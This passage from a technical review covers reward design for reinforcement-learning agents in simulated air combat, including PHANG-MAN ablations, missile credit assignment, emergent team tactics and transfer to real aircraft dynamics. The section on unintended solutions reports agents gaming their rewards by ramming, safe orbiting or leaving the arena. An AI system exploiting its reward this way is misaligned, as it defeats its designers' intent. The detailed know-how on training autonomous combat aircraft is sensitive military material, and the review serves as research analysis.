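PHANG-MAN's control-zone policy, which tried to get behind its opponent, earned a bonus of up to 1 per step for its position, and its published reward contains no bonus for a kill. When it was 2,000 feet directly behind the opponent and on target, it earned 4 per step, and destroying an opponent with full health took 125 steps. This adds up to about 286 after discounting, compared with about 100 for following the opponent indefinitely with the nose just outside the gun cone. But the policy could have earned about 314 by shooting until the opponent was nearly destroyed and then just following it. Pope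 and colleagues do not report this behaviour.

Designers don't always apply the formula exactly. *Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) rewards a drone for each reduction in its distance from a destination, and calls this potential-based. The bonus is −λ(dₜ − dₜ₋₁), where *d* is the distance and λ a weight. This matches the theorem only when γ is 1. With a smaller γ, it equals a potential-based bonus plus a small penalty at each step that grows with distance. The penalty probably does little harm when the task is to reach a destination. In a dogfight, though, an agent may need to move away before attacking again, and the penalty could discourage that.

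The theorem covers the best possible policy, but training may end with a much worse one. It also does not identify which potential will speed up learning. According to Klassen, the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, but using it in a dogfight would require knowing in advance how good every position is. The original proof assumes a single agent, though Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) extended the result to games with several players.

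### Removing the helper terms from PHANG-MAN

Pope and colleagues trained several versions of the policy selector, the network that chose among PHANG-MAN's three flying policies. In agent 9b, the version they submitted to the contest, the selector earned a reward of up to 5 per step for having the opponent in its gun cone and lost up to 5 for being in the opponent's. The only helper terms were a penalty of at most 1 for track angle and a penalty for low altitude. The team kept the angle penalty small so that the gun terms, which resemble the contest's scoring, would dominate.

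For agent 10 they removed both helper terms, and for agents 11a and 11b they restored them. Each agent played 300 games, 100 against each of three opponents:

| Agent | Selector's reward | Wins | Losses | Draws | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9b | Gun, angle and altitude | 191 | 57 | 52 | 134 |
| 10 | Gun only | 150 | 59 | 91 | 91 |
| 11a | Gun, angle and altitude | 179 | 60 | 61 | 119 |
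| 11b | Gun, angle and altitude | 184 | 58 | 58 | 126 |

Agent 10 lost about as often as the others but drew much more. It won 41 fewer games than agent 9b, and 24 of that difference came against one opponent, the conservative shooter. The helper terms seem to have turned draws into wins, perhaps because the angle penalty encouraged the selector to turn the nose toward the opponent when neither aircraft was in a position to fire.

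The agents differed in more than their rewards, so the comparison is not a clean ablation. Agent 9b included the control-zone policy after three weeks of training, and agents 10, 11a and 11b included it after four. Contest-like starts also made up 40% of training for agents 11a and 11b, up from 25%, which should have helped them because the evaluation used similar starts.

Training time mattered. Agent 9a, which differed from 9b in having one day less training, scored 116 to 9b's 134. Pope and colleagues do not state how long they trained agent 10's selector. The gap of 41 wins is too large to be luck in the games, but each version had only one training run, so some of the gap could be luck in training.

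Agent 10's training also included helper terms, because its selector chose among three policies that had learned with them. The experiment therefore tests whether the selector needed helper terms of its own.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In these two years, no one appears to have published a clean ablation of helper rewards in gun combat. The better-controlled experiments use other competitive tasks.

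*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares helper rewards with win-loss rewards in an online strategy game, using four training runs for each. After 24 hours, the agents with helper rewards led by an average of 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70% of games. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63% of games, and the best agent trained only on wins and losses ranked above two of the four with helper rewards. The final agent trained for much longer on wins and losses alone and reached superhuman play. An earlier team had reported that self-play without helper rewards in the same game produced an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. A smaller training budget may explain the difference.

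In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones trained against each other with a sparse reward for competing did better than drones trained with dense helper rewards. In simulation, the drones trained with the sparse reward raced a drone that had trained alone with helper rewards, and won 50 out of 50 races on a figure-of-eight track and 42 out of 50 on a more complex one. Training against an opponent seems to have mattered, since the sparse reward was not often better than the dense one for drones that trained alone. Adding a competition reward to the dense rewards did not help, and often led to more losses.

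A race between two similar drones usually has a winner, so even beginners get a useful signal from the result. Dogfights produce a winner less reliably. Lu and Chen (2025) found in *Empowering Aerial Maneuver Games Through Model-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that once both agents had learned to evade, their engagements often ended in stalemate, which left little to learn from. They also warn that agents trained by self-play on wins and losses alone learn slowly and may settle on a single attack that is easy to counter.

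Another way to make rewards less rare is to make the task easier at first. In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training in stages let a drone earn the real reward for aerobatics early, without hand-designed helper terms. With the same reward but no stages, the drone explored very inefficiently. Pope and colleagues similarly started the shooters' engagements with one aircraft already in the other's gun cone.

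Greco compared two rewards in simulated F-16 dogfights. In the first, whatever one agent gained the other lost. In the second, each agent had its own reward, with extra terms for hits, damage and safe altitude. Agents trained with the first reward landed no shots in ten test engagements, while the two trained with the second landed 6.7 and 2.5 shots on average. However, both rewards contained many helper terms, and the second design also had a larger weapons engagement zone, reaching 1,500 metres and 30 degrees off the nose instead of 900 metres and 15 degrees. Greco also used only one random seed. When he trained agents with the second reward for about 20 times as many engagements, the stronger agent's average rose to 15 shots, so training time made a large difference.

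### Unintended solutions in close combat

Ramming is the clearest example of an unintended solution in air combat. In *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Dogfight*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2024) trained an aircraft to pursue an opponent, lock on and fire its only missile. The aircraft learned to bring the opponent down both by hitting it with the missile and by ramming it. Li and colleagues had expected this and gave a reward of 800 only for a missile hit.

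Li and colleagues' reward may still have encouraged ramming. The agent lost points at every step for distance and pointing error, so it could lose fewer points by ending the engagement early. None of the five reward terms penalised it for losing its own aircraft. They do not discuss this explanation.

Their results also show how far total reward can drift from success. One opponent weaved from side to side and another flew in circles:

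| Agent | Hits, weaving opponent | Total reward | Hits, circling opponent | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with imitation | 100% | 63 | 96.5% | −1,187 |
| Imitation alone | 73% | −1,103 | 65% | −3,055 |
| Reinforcement learning alone (DSAC-v2) | 0% | −826 | 0% | −1,198 |

Against the weaving opponent, the agent that never hit its target earned more total reward than the one that hit 73% of the time. Li and colleagues explain that agents trained by imitation alone sometimes lost control and incurred large penalties, while those that never hit the opponent could still follow it closely. Against the circling opponent, an agent with no hits earned almost as much as one that nearly always hit. Total reward alone therefore did not show whether an agent could shoot down its opponent or only follow it.

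Greco lists "safe orbiting" and indecisive chasing among the behaviours that a badly designed reward can produce. His first reward design may have encouraged such caution. An agent received 5,000 points if only its opponent flew below 1,000 metres or above 10,000 metres, and at most 1 point per step for having the better position. Outlasting the opponent could therefore be worth far more than outmanoeuvring it. Greco suggests the agents may have learned to avoid losing instead of attacking, which would be consistent with the absence of hits.

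An agent can also win because its opponent drops below the hard deck. Eight of agent 9b's 191 wins in the evaluation came this way, as did 14 of agent 11a's 179. These figures don't show whether PHANG-MAN lured its opponents down or the opponents flew badly. PHANG-MAN's published rewards penalised it for flying low and gave it nothing for an opponent's crash, so it had little direct incentive to lure opponents down. Pope and colleagues mention that an opponent could force their agent into many deck hits, which they took as a sign that the agent needed better low-altitude tactics.

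An agent that expects to keep losing points might also learn to crash deliberately, because ending the engagement stops the losses. No published air combat study appears to document this. Designers commonly set heavy crash penalties, such as Greco's 5,000 points, which would discourage it.

Agents can also exploit the edge of the arena. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes agents learning to fight in the video game StarCraft II. They left the area where they could control their units, and the game's own, fairly competent AI took over and fought for them. In air combat, *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* penalizes an agent 5 for leaving the arena and 2 for being destroyed. The rewards are set so that an agent still ends up with a negative total if it destroys two opponents and then leaves.

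### Weights, limits and learning from pilots

Changing the reward weights is the simplest remedy, and it works when the designer knows which behaviour to discourage. But each change requires retraining, which took up to a month for PHANG-MAN's flying policies, and someone has to watch the results. Lu and Chen found that small changes to the balance between rewards for kills and penalties for crashes made the agent either so aggressive that it crashed or so cautious that it would not engage.

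The agents first trained with hand-designed helper rewards like Pope and colleagues'. During self-play, each of these terms was active with a probability of 25%, and in the last stage only damage and health counted. Withdrawing the helper terms in stages keeps their early benefit while limiting their influence on the final policy, although an agent may retain habits it learned at the start.

For crashes, Lu and Chen replaced the hand-set penalty with a limit. The agent maximises its expected reward, J_R, subject to an expected crash cost, J_C, of no more than a chosen budget, *b*. In simplified form, training maximises

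J_R − λ(J_C − b),

where λ is a crash penalty that training adjusts automatically. It rises while the agent crashes too often and falls when the agent is within its budget. The designer chooses an acceptable crash rate, which is easier to interpret than a number of penalty points.

Setting the crash budget still involves a trade-off. With a budget of zero, the agent became passive, won less and drew often. With moderate budgets, it had a better ratio of kills to losses than with no limit. Lu and Chen settled on 0.2, which allows a crash in roughly one engagement in five. That rate may be acceptable in a simulator but would be far too high for real aircraft. The method also relies on the agent's learned model to predict crashes, and limiting crashes does not prevent orbiting.

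Greco limited the controls themselves, using software that checks each command before it reaches the simulated aircraft. The software holds the throttle up and restricts the elevator when the aircraft is close to stalling, and rolls the aircraft back towards level if it banks too far. This prevents some failures, but it can also rule out useful manoeuvres. One of Greco's rewards penalises rolling past 90 degrees, for instance, but Lu and Chen count the barrel roll, which takes an aircraft upside down, among the effective tactics that a weaker agent failed to discover.

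Learning from demonstrations gives the agent examples of success, so it doesn't have to find them by chance. Li and colleagues recorded 20 successful engagements flown by a scripted program, which gave them almost 30,000 pairs of observations and actions. Their agent learned from both the reward and the recordings. In the better of two versions, it imitated the expert only where it estimated that the expert's action was better than its own. TD3, the reinforcement learning algorithm that inspired the design, scored no hits against opponents that flew straight or in circles. With imitation added, the hit rates were 100% and 96.5%, respectively. But the scripted expert already hit every time and the opponents flew fixed patterns, so the experiment is stronger evidence of faster learning than of better tactics.

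Rewards can also be based on recordings of human pilots, but these are expensive to make. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore used only one recording of each manoeuvre, flown by experienced pilots in a sophisticated simulator. The agent was rewarded for following the same sequence of angles as the recording. The climb was described by the direction of flight instead of the aircraft's pitch, because different aircraft can follow different paths at the same pitch. The reward didn't use positions, which would have tied the manoeuvre to one altitude and starting point. This method can teach an agent to fly a good loop, but not when a loop would help against an opponent.

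Pilots can also judge behaviour without demonstrating it. In preference learning, people compare pairs of recorded engagements, and an algorithm fits a reward function to their choices. Pope and colleagues used an informal version of this when they showed playbacks to experts and then adjusted their rewards. Formal preference learning would need many more comparisons, and so more of the pilots' time.

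*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that several reward functions can fit the same demonstrations or comparisons equally well, so even unlimited data would not settle what the reward should be. Head-on gun attacks are a likely example in air combat. Pilots trained under peacetime rules rarely make them, so recordings of their flights would contain very few. The recordings would fit a reward function that treats the attack as a poor tactic, but also one that treats it as a good tactic forbidden by the training rules. The recordings alone could not show which was right, and the two rewards could produce very different agents.

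## Rewards for missile combat and for teams

A simulated gun does its damage while the attacker aims, so the reward for good aim arrives almost at once. A missile may take minutes to reach its target and can miss even after a well-chosen launch, and an aircraft carries only a few. For teams, designers also have to decide which aircraft gets credit for a kill.

### The delay between launch and result

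In *BVR Gym* (2024), an open simulator for combat beyond visual range, a launch lasts roughly two to four minutes of simulated time. Sun and Tan's policies typically decide every 0.4 seconds, and a policy deciding that often would make 300 to 600 further decisions before the launch ended. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 300 steps away keeps about 5% of its weight, and one 600 steps away keeps 0.2%. If the policy decided every ten seconds, the reward would be only 12 to 24 steps away and would keep 89% to 79% of its weight.

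Slower decisions or a higher discount factor therefore preserve the reward, but they do not show which decision earned it. The launch, the turn before it, or the evasive manoeuvre that kept the aircraft alive afterwards may have mattered most.

In *BVR Gym*'s one-on-one scenario, the simulator launches the agent's missiles automatically when conditions allow. Otherwise the agent would have to search for a long time and would lose many missiles by firing out of range. At first the simulator launched none because the agent did not get close enough. Later it regularly launched the agent's first missile, and later still the second. Because the agent never had to decide when to shoot, these changes reflect where it learned to fly.

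### How chance misleads learning

If the reward depends only on who won, training weakens good behaviour after an unlucky miss and strengthens bad behaviour after a lucky hit. *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations* (Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues, 2015) described this problem and tested a remedy. Toubman's doctoral thesis, *Calculated Moves* (2020), reports a version of the experiment with a different missile model.

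In the thesis, two fighters learned to beat a single opponent. They learned by dynamic scripting, not with neural networks. Dynamic scripting assembles a script for each encounter from a library of handwritten if-then rules, such as firing when an enemy on radar is close enough. Each rule has a weight, and rules with higher weights enter the script more often. After an encounter with reward *r*, the weight of each contributing rule changes by 100(*r* − 0.5), but never falls by more than 25.

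Toubman compared three rewards. One depended only on the outcome, giving 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Another used domain knowledge and gave a winning team at least 0.75, plus up to 0.125 for saving missiles and up to 0.125 for winning quickly. A losing team could earn up to 0.125 for lasting a long time and up to 0.125 for firing many missiles, on the reasoning that every launch had been a chance to win.

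The third reward used the probability of a kill. When a missile reached its target, the simulator calculated this probability from the distance flown. It was 100% up to 50 kilometres, 90% at 63, 10% at 71 and zero at 80. The shooter's team earned the probability itself, whether or not the missile would have hit. The target then flew on unharmed, and less reward remained for later missiles. A first missile with a 10% chance earned 0.1 and left 0.9. A second with an 80% chance then earned 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In general, missile *n* earns

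rₙ = Pₙ(1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ₋₁),

which is the probability that all the earlier missiles fail and this one succeeds. A team's total is its chance of winning with the shots that both sides took. Averaged over many encounters, this equals the outcome-only reward, so the third reward removes the luck of individual hits without changing the goal.

The update rule shows how much that luck matters. Suppose only one missile reaches its target:

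| Event | Weight change, outcome only | Weight change, probability of a kill |
|---|---|---|
| A 90% shot misses and the team loses | −25 | +40 |
| A 10% shot hits and the team wins | +50 | −25 |

The opponent followed a script. It either fought normally, held its fire until close range, tried to evade missiles, or switched among these tactics. Toubman ran 150 training runs for each combination of reward and opponent, with 100 or 150 encounters in each run. The learning team's final win rates were:

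| Reward | Normal | Close range | Evasive | Mixed | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 71.5% | 64.5% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 63.5% |
| Domain knowledge | 72.8% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 58.6% | 62.5% |
| Probability of a kill | 79.2% | 72.3% | 68.3% | 66.0% | 71.5% |

The probability-of-kill reward raised the mean by 8 percentage points over the outcome-only reward, a relative gain of 12.6%. Individual runs varied a lot, but each average over 150 runs is accurate to about one point, so the gain is not due to chance. The agents did not learn noticeably faster. In the 2015 experiment, Toubman and colleagues found relative gains of 10% to 19.4% over the other two rewards.

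The domain-knowledge reward did no better than a reward based only on the outcome. Toubman attributes this to its missile and time terms. His update rule suggests a more specific cause. A losing team could earn at most 0.25, and the rule lowers the weights by exactly 25 for any reward between 0 and 0.25. Differences in reward between losses therefore had no effect on learning, while slow or wasteful wins counted for less than other wins.

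The benefit may well be smaller elsewhere, for two reasons. First, encounters with the probability-of-kill reward continued after the first missile arrived, so the agents could learn from more shots per encounter, which may explain part of the gain. Second, the runs were very short. Neural-network policies usually train on many more engagements, from 2,500 in two of the missile studies below to tens of thousands for PHANG-MAN, so more of the luck averages out. The method also needs a simulator that can calculate the probability of a kill, and the agents will learn any errors in that calculation.

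### The usual composite reward

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 reward actual outcomes and add helper terms. In general form, the reward at each step is

rₜ = w₁ × outcome + w₂ × advantage − w₃ × threat − c × shots fired.

*Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* uses the first three terms, with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, for fights between two pairs of aircraft with four missiles each. Its reward has no penalty for firing a missile.

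The outcome term is +1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss, or ±300 after weighting. The agent receives it only at the end of the fight, which can be 15 minutes after the start.

The advantage term is (1 − θ/180°) × e^(−d/D), where θ is the track angle, *d* is the distance to the nearest enemy and *D* is a constant representing the engagement range. An agent receives the most reward for pointing at a nearby enemy, whichever way the enemy faces. This encourages the agent to close to missile range, which also brings it within range of the enemy's missiles. The term can compete with the reward for winning because it is a bonus given at every step, not a potential-based reward. Without discounting, 750 steps at the term's maximum value give the same total reward as a victory.

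The threat term is e^(−m/S), where *m* is the distance to an incoming missile and *S* is a safety distance. It is zero when no missile is coming. An agent can reduce this penalty by outrunning or evading the missile, or avoid the penalty by staying out of range.

The weights determine which of these pressures is stronger. An agent pointing at an enemy at distance *D* receives a reward of 0.4 × 0.37 = 0.15 per step, and a missile at distance *S* adds a penalty of 0.3 × 0.37 = 0.11. When the missile is at half that distance, the penalty rises to 0.18 and exceeds the reward. A higher *w₃* would make the agent more cautious, and a higher *w₂* would make it keep attacking for longer.

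These effects follow from the equations. The paper's reward weights were chosen by trial and kept fixed. Its ablations removed parts of the training method but no reward terms, so the win rate of about 90% does not show that each term was necessary.

### Kill rewards and the price of a shot

Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues make the value of a kill depend on position in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their aircraft have only cannon, but the same design could apply to missiles. The attack policy's kill reward is

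r = 4.5 cos(φ) + 5.5,

which gives 10 for a kill from directly behind, 5.5 from the side and 1 from head-on. The paper calls φ the antenna train angle, which usually means the track angle. But the track angle is always close to zero when a narrow cannon scores a hit, so the reward would then be almost 10 for every kill. The formula matches the paper's description only if φ is the adverse angle.

An agent loses 5 points when it is destroyed. Under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for Heron Systems' agent, it should attack from behind if its chance of winning exceeds 5/(5 + 10), or 33%. The threshold is 48% from the side and 83% head-on, while Heron's equal weights put it at 50% from every direction. This reward should therefore discourage head-on attacks much more strongly than Heron's, though Selmonaj and colleagues do not report the angles from which their agents scored.

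Each shot also subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. Ignoring later consequences, a shot from behind raises the expected reward if it has more than a 1% chance of a kill, and a head-on shot does if it has more than a 10% chance. The penalty mainly stops the agent from firing when it has almost no chance of hitting.

Firing a missile also gives up a later and possibly better shot. Suppose an aircraft has one missile and a 30% chance of hitting now. If it waits, it has a 60% chance of reaching a position from which it would hit 80% of the time. Waiting gives a 48% chance of a hit, so the agent should wait even if there is no penalty for firing. An agent with a limited supply of missiles can therefore learn restraint without a launch penalty, but only if it learns to connect an early launch with the lack of a missile minutes later. A launch penalty gives that feedback immediately.

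*An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* applies a penalty of 6 for launching a missile, although its aircraft carries only one. The stated aim is to prevent unnecessary launches and make exploration more effective. Sun and Tan's simulator has separate penalties for launches and duplicate launches, and researchers can turn either off by setting its weight to zero.

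Too large a penalty for each shot can prevent the agent from learning to shoot. *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress* (2018) tested this in a video game in which a ship attacks a fortress. Keeping the game's original penalty of 2 points per shot, with the other changes to the reward in place, badly harmed learning. This is probably because nearly all of an agent's early shots miss, so it is penalized long before it discovers what shooting can achieve. The game is much simpler than air combat, but an agent learning to use missiles faces the same problem, with a longer delay between each shot and its result.

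A reward term for ammunition can also encourage waste. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds such a term to its kill reward to encourage efficiency. As printed, the term is (maximum − remaining)/maximum, which is zero with a full load and one when nothing is left, so an agent would earn more for a kill if it had used more ammunition. This may be a misprint, but if the code contains the same error, the win rate alone would not reveal it.

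*Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation* therefore also measures the number of missiles used per opponent destroyed. Its best agent succeeded in 94.8% of engagements against an easy opponent and 76.8% against a hard one, a learned pursuer with its own weapons and countermeasures.

### Sharing credit within a team

If every aircraft in a team earns the same reward for a kill, training reinforces the behaviour even of aircraft that contributed nothing, but if only the shooter earns it, its teammates have no reason to help by distracting the enemy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat* (Pierron and Lahire, 2026) describes this credit assignment problem as one of the main difficulties of training several agents together.

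Toubman gave both aircraft the sum of the team's rewards, so each earned something for setting up the other's shot. He also argued against rewarding each aircraft for time spent in safety, because one may need to put itself in danger briefly so that the other can fire.

*DRG-MAPPO* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Both aircraft share the rewards for kills, losses and the final result, but each also has its own reward terms for advantage and threat. A high-level policy assigns each aircraft a role, such as leader or supporter, which it keeps for a set period. During training, a separate network that sees the whole battlefield estimates how well the fight is going, which helps to separate an aircraft's contribution from what would have happened anyway. In flight, each aircraft is meant to act on its own observations.

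The reported win rates come from very different tests:

| Study | Fight | Opponents | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toubman | Two against one, missiles | Scripted | 71.5% |
| *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | Three against three, cannon | Learned flying policies, assigned at random | 90% |
| The same | Ten against ten, cannon | The same | 83% |
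| *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* | Two against two, missiles | A rule-based agent, later joined by learned ones | About 90%, in training |
| Liu and colleagues | Two against two, missiles | Agents trained by other methods | 69.9% on average |

In the cannon fights, a learned commander chose among three flying policies for each aircraft. The opponents had the same kind of flying policies but no commander, so they could fly well but did not coordinate. The baseline, a single policy without a commander, won none of its fights. It had also trained without the gradual increase in difficulty, so the comparison does not show how much the commander contributed.

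Liu and colleagues' agents reached a peak win rate of 87% in training, compared with 69.9% in the tournament against agents trained by other methods. High win rates in training can be misleading. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* reports that a version trained only against opponents of fixed difficulty also won very often, and attributes this to overfitting to a single strategy.

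### Emergent tactics and written-in tactics

A tactic is emergent if the agents discover it because it helps them win, without a training signal that specifically favours it. Liu and colleagues say that their aircraft learned to focus fire on one enemy in this way. They are right that the reward has no term for it. But the training also included a second task, in which the network had to predict which enemy was the best target. The correct answer was the enemy with the lowest score on

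distance − α₁ × (own radar lock) + α₂ × (enemy's radar lock) − α₃ × (friendly missiles already tracking it).

The last term makes an enemy a better target when a teammate has already fired at it, which is nearly the definition of focused fire. The prediction task shares part of its network with the flying policy, so training on it can influence the aircraft's actions. Liu and colleagues describe the task as a way to foster focused fire, so the tactic is better described as one they encouraged through this task rather than through the reward.

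It is also not clear that the reward alone would have led the aircraft to focus their fire. If two missiles each have an independent 50% chance of a kill, they have a 75% chance of destroying at least one enemy whether they are fired at the same enemy or at different ones, and firing at different enemies adds a 25% chance of destroying both. Focusing fire is better only if firing at the same target raises the missiles' chance of a kill, for example because the target cannot evade both. In the example Liu and colleagues show, the aircraft did fire from different angles, which might have that effect.

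They report a second emergent tactic, in which the supporter flies forward to draw fire while the leader attacks from the side. Part of this behaviour also has a simpler explanation. The advantage term rewards each aircraft for flying towards the nearest enemy, so the supporter would have a reason to fly forward even if it had not learned to act as bait.

Determining whether a tactic emerged requires checking everything that shaped the policy, including the available actions. Liu and colleagues' agents can select a ready-made manoeuvre for evading missiles, so they learn when to evade but not how. In Sun and Tan's default setup, the simulator picks the target, so a policy can't learn how to divide targets among a team. The commander in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* chooses targets, but it earns a bonus for assigning an aircraft an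 enemy that is close and almost straight ahead.

*Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) went a step further by defining tactics in advance and counting how often defenders used them in a simulated contest against attackers. Trained defenders spread out to cover several threats in 92.6% of episodes and concentrated on one in 81.4%, while agents acting at random did either in less than 1%. This shows that the behaviour was learned, but not which part of the training caused it.

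To test whether focused fire is an emergent tactic, researchers need to retrain the agents without the suspected cause. Liu and colleagues removed the whole target-prediction task in one comparison, but they measured the effect on the win rate, not on how often the aircraft focused their fire. A more direct test would set α₃ to zero, change nothing else, and count how often both aircraft fire at the same enemy. If they did so just as often, the claim of emergence would be much stronger.

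Drone racing provides a cleaner example. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, drones rewarded for racing success learned to block each other. One drone forced its rival wide and into a gate frame. The drones also passed the final gate at 8.3 metres per second against a competitive opponent, but at 5.4 metres per second after the opponent had crashed. The speed difference is good evidence that the policy took its opponent into account, though a single illustrated block does not show how common blocking was.

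Outsiders can rarely run such tests on air combat agents. Pierron and Lahire's table includes ten studies that train several aircraft together, and only four of them have open code.

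## Transfer to different aircraft dynamics

A simulator's flight dynamics model only approximates how an aircraft responds to commands. A policy can therefore fly a different aircraft badly even if its tactics are sound. Researchers have measured this by flying trained policies on small drones and by swapping aircraft within a simulator. The remedies they have tried all depend on assumptions about the new aircraft, and most reduce performance somewhat.

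### How a policy comes to depend on its simulator

The policy learns how much elevator to apply, and when, to bring the simulated aircraft's nose onto the target. The same amount and timing may be wrong for another aircraft.

Suppose Blue is in a level 9 g turn, with its nose moving at 21 degrees per second, and has to keep it within one degree of Red to score hits. Any of these illustrative errors could spoil its aim:

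| Difference from the simulator | Effect on Blue's nose |
|---|---|
| Aerodynamic error: the aircraft turns 5% more slowly | About 1° short after one second |
| Actuator lag: the response builds up gradually, trailing the command by 50 milliseconds | About 1° behind |
| Delay: each command takes effect 60 milliseconds late | About 1.3° behind |
| Update rate: the policy decides 10 times a second instead of 50 | Moves 2.1° between decisions instead of 0.4° |

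These values are realistic for small drones. The real quadcopter in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2022) had a radio delay of 60 milliseconds. Van Hamersveld and colleagues' interceptor received telemetry only 10 to 20 times a second, well below the rate used in training.

A policy observes the aircraft's new state at every step, so it can correct many small errors, but late corrections can make them worse. If the nose is short of the target because the last command has not yet taken full effect, adding more elevator will make it overshoot, and repeated late corrections can make the aircraft oscillate. The policy has less time to react if the aircraft is unstable. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) tested a simple hand-designed controller on a simulated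 F-16. The controller worked over a much wider range of settings in pitch than in roll, which the paper attributes to the aircraft's lower stability in roll.

An uncorrected, constant acceleration error *a* puts the aircraft ½*at*² away from its predicted position after *t* seconds. An error of 1 metre per second squared therefore shifts the aircraft by half a metre after one second and 50 metres after ten. In a dogfight the opponent also reacts to the changed position, so the real and simulated fights may soon have little in common.

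The reward also affects transfer. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, drones trained against each other with a sparse reward had a smaller gap between simulated and real speeds than drones trained alone with dense helper rewards, and they crashed less in real flight. Drones trained against each other with dense rewards transferred poorly, so competition alone does not explain the difference.

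### Rounding errors that changed who won

When Pope and colleagues ran their agent on a different type of graphics processor from the one used in training, some wins became losses and vice versa, even though the simulated scenarios were identical. The networks, inputs and software were also the same, but the outputs differed by about one millionth. At 50 decisions a second, these differences quickly moved the simulated F-16 off its original path. Pope and colleagues suspect that the processors round numbers differently, but they did not confirm it.

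The errors must have grown, because their sum is far too small to explain the effect. A full 300-second engagement has 15,000 decisions, and 15,000 errors of one millionth add up to only 0.015, on a scale where full deflection of a control is typically 1. But a difference that doubles every second grows about a millionfold in 20 seconds. PHANG-MAN's policy selector may also have magnified small differences. It activated whichever flying policy scored highest, so a tiny change could switch policies when two were almost tied.

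To remedy this, Pope and colleagues trained all the policies with observations truncated to six decimal places and actions to two. Actions of 0.537281 and 0.537282 then both become 0.53, so the aircraft moves identically in both cases and the next observations match.

Truncation does not always remove small differences. Outputs of 0.529999 and 0.530000 become 0.52 and 0.53, which makes the difference 10,000 times larger. If outputs are spread evenly, two that differ by one millionth will fall on opposite sides of such a boundary about once in 10,000 values, or about once every 50 seconds with four controls set 50 times a second. Truncation should keep two runs identical for longer, but they may still diverge before an engagement ends. It does not seem to have hurt performance much. Agent 7, which did not use it, had 111 more wins than losses in the 300-game evaluation, and agent 9a, which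 used it throughout, had 116 more.

Results changed in both directions on the second processor, so the agent's average win rate may have stayed the same. But a single engagement is weak evidence about a policy, since a negligible change may reverse the result. An error in the simulated drag or thrust is more serious because it affects every engagement in a consistent way and is usually far larger than one millionth. Truncation does not correct such an error.

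### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains the policy on many slightly different versions of the aircraft. Before each simulated episode, the software draws values for properties such as mass, drag, motor strength and delay from ranges that the designer has chosen, and it keeps them fixed until the episode ends. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) writes the quantity that training maximises, in essence, as

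E_ξ [ E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] ],

where ξ stands for the values drawn. The inner expectation is the usual expected total reward for one version of the aircraft, and the outer one averages over all the versions.

The method assumes that the designer has varied the right properties over ranges that include the real values. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026) recommends always including motor lag and delay, which it says are usually the biggest unmodelled effects on small quadcopters. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied thrust, drag and inertia by 10%, mass by 5%, and delay up to 40 milliseconds. Its dynamics models were accurate, but individual drones differ and some aerodynamic effects are hard to model. *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning* varied drag much more, by 50% either way, and delay from 4 to 36 milliseconds.

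Wider ranges have a price. The policy has to do reasonably well on every version of the aircraft, so it can't fully exploit any of them. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, measured this trade-off on two real racing quadcopters, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers. They trained policies with different amounts of randomisation and flew each one three times for 12 seconds. A general policy trained on ranges wide enough to include both drones. The average rewards were:

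| Randomisation | 3-inch drone, simulated | 3-inch drone, real | 5-inch drone, simulated | 5-inch drone, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 8 | 99 | 13 |
| 10% | 78 | 60 | 95 | 72 |
| 20% | 70 | 56 | 90 | 71 |
| 30% | 61 | 54 | 74 | 63 |
| Ranges covering both drones | 70 | 49 | 77 | 61 |

The policies with no randomisation were the best in simulation but by far the worst in real flight, where they soon stopped passing through the gates. Policies with 10% randomisation flew well, and more than that reduced the reward in real flight. There were few flights, but the three results for each policy were close together, and the pattern was the same on both drones.

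In simulation, policies trained for one drone almost always crashed on the other, even with 30% randomisation, because the two drones' thrust ranges did not overlap. The 3-inch drone's thrust parameter is 14.3, so its policy trained on values up to 18.6. The 5-inch drone's is 27.1, and 30% below that is 19.0. The general policy flew both drones but was slower than the best specialised policies.

Ferede and colleagues also tried giving the general policy either its recent observations and actions, which might have been enough to identify the drone, or the drone's true parameters. Neither clearly helped, though they suggest that longer training or different settings might change this.

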